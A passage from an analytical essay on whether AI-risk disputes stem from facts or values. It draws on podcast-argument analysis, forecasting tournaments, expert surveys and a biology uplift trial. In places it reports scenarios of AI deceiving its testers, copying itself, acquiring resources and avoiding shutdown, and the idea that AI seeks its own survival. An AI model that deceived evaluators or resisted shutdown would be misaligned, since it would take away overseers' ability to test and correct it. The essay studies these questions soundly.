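The third topic is human relationships, including AI companions and social robots. (The paper labels it "S-risk", a term that usually means a risk of suffering on an enormous scale.) Here values are the root of 30% of disagreements and account for a third of all conflicts. The 30% is about four percentage points above the baseline, which is not a statistically significant difference. The 255 pairs come from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs, so the effective sample is smaller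 than 255. To allow for this, Koçak and colleagues repeatedly resampled the conclusions instead of the pairs, and got a 95% interval for the difference running from 9 points below the baseline to 17 above.

This uncertainty is about whether values are the root more often than their frequency predicts. Even if they are not, 30% is a large share, so the reduction is much weaker for relationships than for employment.

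For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who runs the AI companion company Replika, said that 80% of its conversations make users feel better immediately. Huberman prefers real human interaction and thinks it undesirable for AI to replace it in dating, but he doesn't dispute any such figure in his argument. The models found three conflicts between the two, all about values. More data on users' moods would probably not settle them.

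### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are near opposite ends of the debate on existential risk. LeCun concludes that scenarios of sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence are implausible, while Yampolskiy concludes that superintelligence poses overwhelming risks that nobody can adequately control. The 2025 version of the paper includes both full chains of premises, 12 for LeCun and 31 for Yampolskiy. The table matches premises that address the same question.

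| Question | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can people control it? | Designers can control how an AI behaves | Controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible |
| Where does its behaviour come from? | Intelligence does not by itself bring a desire to dominate | Modern AI emerges from training processes that people poorly understand |
| Can people learn from failures? | Jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements | A single failure could be irreversible and fatal |
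| Will safeguards keep up? | Society will improve them as AI becomes more capable | Safety work already lags far behind |
| Is there time to test? | Gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures | No test can rule out that an AI is deceiving its testers |
| Which outcomes are bad? | No premise | Extinction, extreme suffering, and the loss of purpose or power |

The models marked the first row as the root and labelled it factual. This is partly reasonable, because LeCun's gradual timetable would only delay the problem if control were impossible, and much of Yampolskiy's argument would fail if designers could control superintelligence.

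But the third row looks like a separate root. Someone might accept that control is possible in principle and still think that people will fail on the first attempt and never get another. The 2025 method allowed only one root per pair, so it could not record this.

The "factual" label is also loose. Nobody can check today whether people will be able to control a superintelligence, so the claim is closer to a forecast, or to a theory about what causes AI systems to behave as they do. If the models often labelled such claims as factual, well under 19% of the roots concern facts that can be checked today.

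Yampolskiy stated none of his five value premises. Four of them are claims that a terrible outcome would be bad, and LeCun would surely agree. On the premises in these chains, the two disagree about how AI works and what it will do, as the reduction predicts.

In 2025, Koçak and colleagues found the same division across most of the existential risk debate. One side treats AI as something people design, and the other treats it as something that emerges in ways its designers cannot foresee. The researchers thought experiments or simulations could directly test only a few of the resulting questions, such as what regulation would achieve. They expected evidence to have little effect on other questions, such as whether the danger comes from human misuse or from advanced AI itself.

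### Altman and Dalio

Altman and Dalio both expect AI and automation to eliminate jobs. Altman concludes that the change will lead to a richer society and is no cause for concern. Dalio wants people to treat it as an emergency and make a serious plan. The models found four roots:

- **Causal:** whether the gains will spread widely or go mostly to a few.
- **Causal:** whether new jobs will appear without help or displaced workers will need deliberate policy.
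- **Evaluative:** whether the transition is desirable or seriously harmful.
- **Evaluative:** whether a change that benefits people on average, but harms many of them, calls for urgent action.

Koçak and colleagues call this pair rare because the two men disagree as much about values as about mechanisms. The first evaluative root is doubtful, however, because most people would accept both Altman's premise that moving people from worse jobs to better ones is good and Dalio's that polarisation, disenfranchisement and unequal education are bad. The two men may well agree about which outcomes are desirable and disagree only about which one is coming. If so, this root follows from the first causal one.

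The other evaluative root is more convincing because it concerns how much the losers' harm should count against everyone else's benefit, which is a dispute over weights in Robert and Zeckhauser's scheme. But Dalio stated neither of the evaluative premises assigned to him. The models inferred both from his conclusion, so even this example depends partly on how they reconstructed his argument.

### The size of a risk is not a policy

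Friedman's claim was about policy, but most of the conclusions on existential risk are about the size of a risk. LeCun, for example, concludes that certain scenarios are implausible. A statement about what is good or bad cannot support that conclusion, because wanting or not wanting something to happen doesn't change how likely it is. Any sound argument about the size of a risk must therefore rest on positive premises, plus perhaps some definitions. Disputes of this kind are factual by construction, so finding that their roots are mostly positive is little evidence about whether policy disputes reduce to facts.

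The appendix groups the arguments in the existential risk debate under five questions. It does not count how many conclusions concern the size of a risk and how many concern policy, but it allows a rough estimate.

| Question | Chains |
| --- | --- |
| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control? | 64 |
| How quickly could decisive capability emerge? | 56 |
| Will advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 36 |
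| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 32 |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting on its own? | 28 |

Only the question about precaution is close to a policy question, and it accounts for 32 of the 216 chains, or 15%. Even there, few of the arguments address a particular measure. One is that survival requires halting AI development, and four are that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out more concrete concerns. Others are about complacency or the influence of science fiction.

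Values seem to matter most on the question of succession. Some speakers see a future that belongs to machines as a continuation of life from Earth, while others see it as the end of everything valuable. One argues that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a pathogen, because the AI might go on to do something interesting. So not everyone in this debate ranks the outcomes the same way, even if LeCun and Yampolskiy do.

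Koçak and colleagues' comparison of opposing pairs covered only existential risk, employment and relationships, although their material also included policy. The models assigned each conclusion up to three topics, and 157 of the 3,215 assignments were to regulation, standards and governance.

Pairing the regulation conclusions in the same way would still not quite test Friedman's claim, because optimists about AI don't necessarily oppose regulation. Yampolskiy thinks a global pause is necessary but infeasible. Someone who shared his view of the danger might campaign for a pause anyway or give up on it. A better test would pair people for and against a specific measure, such as a licence for training the largest models, and look for the causes of their disagreement.

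One of the published examples does include a policy conclusion. The economist Paul Krugman said that universal basic income was not currently warranted because robots were not taking all the jobs, and that he might reconsider if they were. Mass job loss is therefore a potential crux for him, which fits Friedman's claim well. The models compared him with the investor Kai-Fu Lee and found two roots, one factual and one a forecast. But Lee argued about which jobs AI would displace first and did not mention basic income, so the two disagree about the labour market rather than about policy. Altman and Dalio come closer to disagreeing about whether to act, and the models found values at half of their roots.

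### How far to trust the percentages

One host chose the guests. In the 2025 version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, while people from public policy were underrepresented. Such a group may well argue more about mechanisms, and less about whose interests should count, than a legislature would. Koçak and colleagues reply that the guests are not meant to be a random sample, and that they are influential people who shape many others' opinions. Their influence is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show that voters or officials disagree for the same reasons.

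The podcast is also a poor source on misuse. Biological weapons account for only 16 of the 3,215 topic assignments.

Unstated values are a more serious problem. Speakers left 42.5% of evaluative premises unstated, and the models had to infer them. The natural choice is a premise that makes the argument coherent without adding anything controversial, such as "human extinction is bad". Opponents will almost always agree with it, but they may disagree about how bad extinction would be compared with, say, a ten-year delay in curing diseases. This comparison determines the tolerance threshold, B/H, in the rule from the first section, yet it would rarely appear in a chain whose value premises mostly have the form "X is good" or "X is bad". The method is therefore likely to miss many disputes over how much risk to accept.

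The type labels are questionable in both directions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI systems built to capture human intimacy as psychological and social weapons of mass destruction, and the models labelled this a factual premise, although it plainly includes a judgement. Koçak and colleagues classified a dispute between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as evaluative, but it was about whether anyone can validly put a probability on catastrophe. That is a dispute over standards of evidence, which people can have even if they agree about what is good.

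Human checks covered the first stage best. Two reviewers independently read 200 chains of reasoning, and neither found any invented content. For 196 of the chains, neither reviewer had any reservations. The main check on the later stages, which produce the percentages, is whether the models' results matched. On existential risk, the first two models found the same conflict about 74% of the time and gave it the same type in 85% of those cases. The 15% where the types differed is larger than the entire evaluative share of the roots, so that share could easily be off by several points.

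There is some reason to suspect that the models share a bias, which agreement between them would not reveal. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, gave people short stories about two managers who disagreed over a workplace daycare centre or a green technology. Some participants learned only that the managers had different opinions. On a five-point scale, they rated different beliefs about cause and effect as a likelier source of the dispute (3.94) than different moral views (3.50). Language models diagnosed similar stories nearly as well as people did but, like people, attributed too much to causal beliefs. If newer models still have this tendency, they will have classified some disputes over values as causal.

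The method of the podcast study changed between its two versions, so comparing them gives a further check. The table shows the roots of disagreement on existential risk.

| Share of roots | 2025 version | 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal, forecast and factual | 82% | 85% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
| Moral or evaluative | 1% | 11% |

The positive share barely changed, so the finding that these disputes are mostly factual in the broad sense seems fairly robust. The value share rose about ninefold. The switch from one root per pair to several may explain part of the rise, and the newer evaluative category also seems broader. In the 2025 version, speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated, about twice the share in the later version. On this evidence, the value share could be anywhere from almost zero to more than a tenth, and it could be even higher if the models missed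 disputes over how much risk to accept.

Interviews also can't show what would happen if opponents questioned each other and had to defend their estimates. Koçak and colleagues cite an adversarial collaboration as support, in which forecasters on opposite sides of the AI debate did this.

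## Forecasting studies and expert surveys: what happens when opponents compare reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, has twice had people with opposing views on AI risk exchange evidence and explain their reasoning. Both times the two sides ended almost as far apart as they had started.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to an account it wrote with Rose Hadshar, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions) and 89 experts. They worked through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to share their best arguments.

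The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's view. They also found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI, so the results of those years will do little to show which group is right about 2100.

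Some of the short-range forecasts can now be scored. The median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that level in 2025, five years before the experts' median forecast and ten years before the superforecasters'. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a September 2025 follow-up which found that superforecasters had given only 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that occurred. That figure is second-hand, but it also suggests that superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

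The experts were somewhat better at predicting the speed of progress, but that doesn't mean they are probably right about extinction too. The risk also depends on whether advanced AI would want to harm people, whether it could, and how governments would respond, and a mathematics contest provides little evidence on any of those.

### Eleven against eleven

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants had not engaged with each other enough, or that many had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. The institute designed its second project partly to test this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk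 debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

The sceptical group had 11 members, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, the institute wanted 11 people likely to put it above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

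The institute picked people by their forecasts, which guaranteed a large gap between the groups. The project therefore can't show what share of AI disputes are about predictions, but it does show what happens to a dispute about predictions after a lot of argument.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, about the importance of this century, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise their views. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

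The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

Little of even this small movement came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how policymakers and the public responded to AI that spring, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, and one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

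### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that would or would not happen by 2030. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four into questions that people spent about an hour on. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The institute then worked out what each person's forecast of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

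A good crux has to be reasonably likely to go either way and has to change the forecast when it does. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a score called the value of information. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the crux event. The score is the amount by which a person expects their uncertainty about U to fall once they learn whether C happened:

value of information = h(P(U)) − P(C) × h(P(U given C)) − P(not C) × h(P(U given not C))

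Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%.

Suppose Alice thinks the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and the crux a 35% chance. She would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 28% if the crux happened and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. Using base-10 logarithms, her uncertainty starts at 0.217, and she expects it to fall by 0.0045, or about 2%. For a typical concerned participant, the better cruxes had an expected reduction of about this size.

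The table gives median answers to a few of the questions, with the concerned group's first in each cell. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not match any one person's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Catastrophe forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
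| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |
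| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative event by 2030 would be a change of mind among people it already trusted. These were alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, for the concerned group, and other superforecasters for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, and doubt that they would simply be deferring.

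Economic growth is a common topic in arguments about AI, but it was useless as a crux for the median member of either group. So was a legal requirement to test AI systems, even though the two groups disagreed widely about whether the United States would introduce one.

A second score measured how far an event would bring two people's forecasts together. The highest-scoring question was whether, by 2030, evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For example, a sceptic with the alias Blake started at 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael started at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake's forecast would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the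 gap would narrow to about 19. The second outcome is more likely on their combined forecasts, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement on average.

So even the best crux would not bring the two sides to a middle position. It would reduce their disagreement mostly because the concerned side would become a little less worried if several years passed without bad news.

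These conditional forecasts are shaky. In the quick version of one question, the median concerned participant said two AI-caused disasters with growing death tolls would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. In the longer version, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast. Concerned participants mostly said particular policies would change their forecasts little, yet a few lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy news.

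### Why a factual dispute can last

Nobody will know whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in time for today's decisions, and weaker evidence may not settle the matter sooner.

Part of the reason is that a person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If it doesn't, they should change it now. Someone whose forecast is 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching 20%, since 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. Consistent sceptics therefore have to expect future evidence to leave them sceptical.

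Changing their minds would also take very strong evidence. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% therefore takes evidence that is about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A test result that was four times as likely would be impressive by ordinary standards, but the sceptic would need about four such results, all independent, to move that far.

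People can also agree that something would be important and disagree about what it would mean. Participants considered what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both sides of the AI risk debate were split on this, so more data on growth might not reduce the disagreement.

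Some evidence would probably push people further apart. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15%. If they did not, which Riley thought more likely, Riley's forecast would rise to about 34%. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not move either way. The disagreement is expected to grow by about 10%.

Opponents in other fields seem to have had more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations that had finished or nearly finished. They classified about 34% of the answers as reporting a change of belief, 24% as reporting none and 41% as "complicated". People who gave up on such projects did not respond, so these figures probably overstate the projects' success. The scholars could also usually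 design an experiment together and look at the result, whereas the AI forecasters had only each other's arguments and eight weeks of news.

### Which claim is extraordinary?

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the disagreement went beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, so each in effect put the burden of proof on the other. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades. The concerned group thought it more extraordinary to claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something much smarter, since many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

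One concerned participant described the difference as a choice of default. Sceptics tended to list the things that all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that all have to go right for it to survive. For example, suppose there are four independent hurdles, such as controlling the first dangerous systems or getting governments to cooperate, and each has a 70% chance of going well. If a catastrophe requires failure at all four, its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If a single failure is enough, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Two people could therefore agree on the odds at every hurdle and still differ by a factor of more than 90 on the risk of catastrophe. In Robert and Zeckhauser's scheme, this is a dispute over the model rather than the estimates.

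The sceptics also trusted long theoretical arguments less, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Like the dispute between Cronin and Bostrom, this one is over standards of evidence, so it is hard to classify as a dispute about either predictions or values. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know what causes it, but the possibilities they suggest include professional training, personality and social incentives. They also say motivated reasoning is possible, in which case values could be affecting the forecasts.

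Values came up in one place, when participants were asked for the best arguments on the concerned side. Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to mention precaution, the idea that a potentially terrible outcome deserves great care even if it is unlikely. This argument supports a low tolerance threshold, and someone can accept it without changing their forecast.

### A gap of 167 times

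The final medians of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 167. Under the rule B > pH, two people with the same values and these forecasts would choose opposite policies whenever their shared threshold, B/H, lay between 0.12% and 20%. A difference in values would cancel the gap exactly only if the sceptic rated the disaster about 167 times as bad, relative to the benefit, as the concerned person does.

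Bringing them to the same decision may take less. With B = 1 and H = 100 for both, the sceptic expects a harm of 0.12 and permits the system, while the concerned person expects a harm of 20 and refuses. The sceptic would refuse if H rose above about 833, 8.3 times its original value. The concerned person would permit if H fell below 5, a twentieth of its original value. The two factors multiply to 167 wherever the shared threshold lies between the two people's estimates. If the threshold is close to the sceptic's estimate, an argument about values can change the sceptic's decision easily, but the concerned person's only with difficulty.

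Values might differ by that much, since a person who counts trillions of future people could rate extinction as hundreds of times worse than a person who counts only the eight billion alive now. But for values to close the policy gap, the sceptics would have to be the ones who gave extinction more weight, and nothing in the project suggests that they did. If the concerned group cared more about future generations, which seems at least as likely, values would widen the gap.

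The figure of 167 also depends on using medians. The group means were 23.8% and 0.46%, a factor of about 52. The most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant nearly agreed, finishing at 2% and 2.4%. The gap between the groups shrinks quickly as the question becomes broader.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
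| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, loss of half the population or very low well-being, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| The same, within the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The two groups' forecasts over a thousand years were nearly the same. Both also thought AI would probably surpass people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

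Whether that difference in timing matters for policy depends partly on facts, such as whether people in 2200 will be better able to deal with the problem. It also depends on how much weight someone gives to people who will live centuries from now.

Some of the sceptics sounded open to precaution. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. For that person, much of the dispute over probabilities makes no difference to policy, so people can disagree widely about the facts and still want the same thing done.

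### What divides AI researchers

The 22 forecasters were unusual people who had spent weeks on the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group of 111 AI specialists. Most had written machine learning papers, and about two-thirds were academics. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those with an interest in safety may have been more willing to answer.

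Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, as means to those goals. This idea is central to many arguments for existential risk.

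Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows seven of them, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the mean rating in each group. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
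| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

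The statement with the most support is normative, and the ones that split the sample most evenly are wholly or partly about how AI works and how soon it will arrive. This pattern seems to fit the reduction but gives it limited support. "Should be concerned" is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify how much concern or what should be given up for it. "Worth worrying about" and "overstated" mix a forecast with a judgement about what deserves attention. The safety researchers' averages also come from ten people at most.

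There is only weak evidence for Field's suggestion that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some of that correlation probably exists because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents short texts to read, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI, their views barely changed. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are stronger evidence against the suggestion, because they could explain instrumental convergence to their opponents' satisfaction, or close to it, and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

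### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers may be different. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

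Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, though 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
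| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views more after an hour with one persuasive speaker than most of the forecasters did after eight weeks with determined opponents. This is partly what one would expect if the newcomers were learning something new, since people learn more from hearing an argument the first time than the tenth. But one would also expect it if they heard mostly one side, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, Soares was studying the effect of his own speech, nobody checked whether the changes lasted, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

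Before the talk, 93% of the same audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed after it. Since 43% had initially put the risk below 40%, at least 36% of the audience must have supported making it a priority while putting the risk below 40%. Kestin and Soares did not ask what people would give up for that priority, a question more likely to reveal differences in values.

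### Estimates, values and policy views in the same people

Fuchs and colleagues could compare predictions with values because they asked the same economists about both, and about specific policies. Field did part of this by asking respondents about their beliefs and also when people should build AGI, which is close to a policy question. The options ran from "never" to as fast as possible. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (mean rating 3.4), while those who never wanted it built mostly disagreed (mean 1.8). Beliefs about AI therefore seem to go with views about what to do, more clearly than economists' estimates of job losses went with their views on the minimum wage.

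But Field did not measure how respondents weigh present benefits against a small chance of disaster, or current people against future ones. Someone who distrusts the off switch may also care more about future generations, so a correlation between two answers can't separate the effect of that belief from the effect of that concern.

To separate them, a survey would have to measure those values and ask what people expect a particular rule to achieve. Suppose a disaster would be a loss of 100, and requiring a licence to train the largest models would halve its probability but impose a loss of 1. Someone who puts the probability at 20% would expect the rule to reduce the expected loss by 10, and would support it. Someone who puts it at 0.12% would expect a reduction of only 0.06, and would oppose it. But a third person might also put it at 20% and oppose the rule because they think developers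 would move abroad.

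## Trials and tests of misuse: does new evidence narrow the dispute?

The forecasters who argued about extinction had little evidence beyond the news and each other's reasoning. Disputes about misuse are easier to test, because researchers can give an AI model to volunteers, or try it on a piece of software, and measure the results. If these disputes are mostly factual, good measurements should bring the two sides closer to agreement.

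Two recent disputes show how far new evidence narrows disagreement. One is about whether language models help people with the work involved in making a biological weapon. The other is about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking.

### How far one result should move people

Suppose two people give probabilities of 80% and 20% to the claim that models provide serious help to attackers. A trial then finds no effect. Both agree that this result had a 40% chance if the claim is true, since the trial could easily miss a real effect, and a 90% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first person's new probability is

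(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 64%

and the second person's is 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. Both have become more sceptical, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 60 points to 54.

A more sensitive trial would narrow the disagreement more. If the trial had only a 5% chance of finding nothing when the claim is true, a null result would lower the two people's probabilities for the claim to about 18% and 1%, leaving a gap of 17 points. The value of a null result therefore depends on how often the trial would miss a real effect.

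Even the sensitive trial leaves the ratio between the two people's odds unchanged. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the first person's odds are 16 times the second's. The result multiplies both odds by the same number, so they still differ by a factor of 16 afterwards. The gap in percentage points shrinks only because both probabilities approach zero.

All this assumes the two people agree on what the result means. Suppose instead that the first person thinks the trial used outdated models and had a 70% chance of finding nothing even if the claim is true, while the second puts that chance at 5%. Their probabilities for the claim would then be about 76% and 1%, further apart than when they started.

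### The laboratory trial

The largest public test of biological misuse took place in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

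The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them. The table gives the actual results and the median forecasts reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
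| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents overestimated both the novices and the AI. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst forecasts, although this could be partly chance because there were only 17 of them.

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group finished, which was not a significant difference. However, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI reducing that chance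 by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The trial was less sensitive than planned because far fewer people finished than expected. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The nine finishers give a rough idea of how much the main result should change anyone's mind. The groups were almost equal in size, so if AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group was about 25%. If AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing, about two-thirds of finishers should have come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four falls to about 10%. The table repeats this calculation for larger effects and applies it to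 starting beliefs of 80% and 20%. Each row compares one possible effect with no effect.

| AI multiplies the chance of finishing by | Chance of the actual split | From 80% | From 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 62% | 9% |
| 3 | 4% | 39% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 11% | 1% |

So the trial should nearly end an argument about whether mid-2025 models made novices five times as likely to succeed, but it does about as little as the weak trial in the first example to settle whether they made novices twice as likely to succeed.

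### What people concluded

Parry and colleagues had also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

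The forecasts also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues found a much narrower range in the second. This is the best evidence in either dispute that a measurement can reduce disagreement, but by then the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, and some may have just moved towards the middle of the group.

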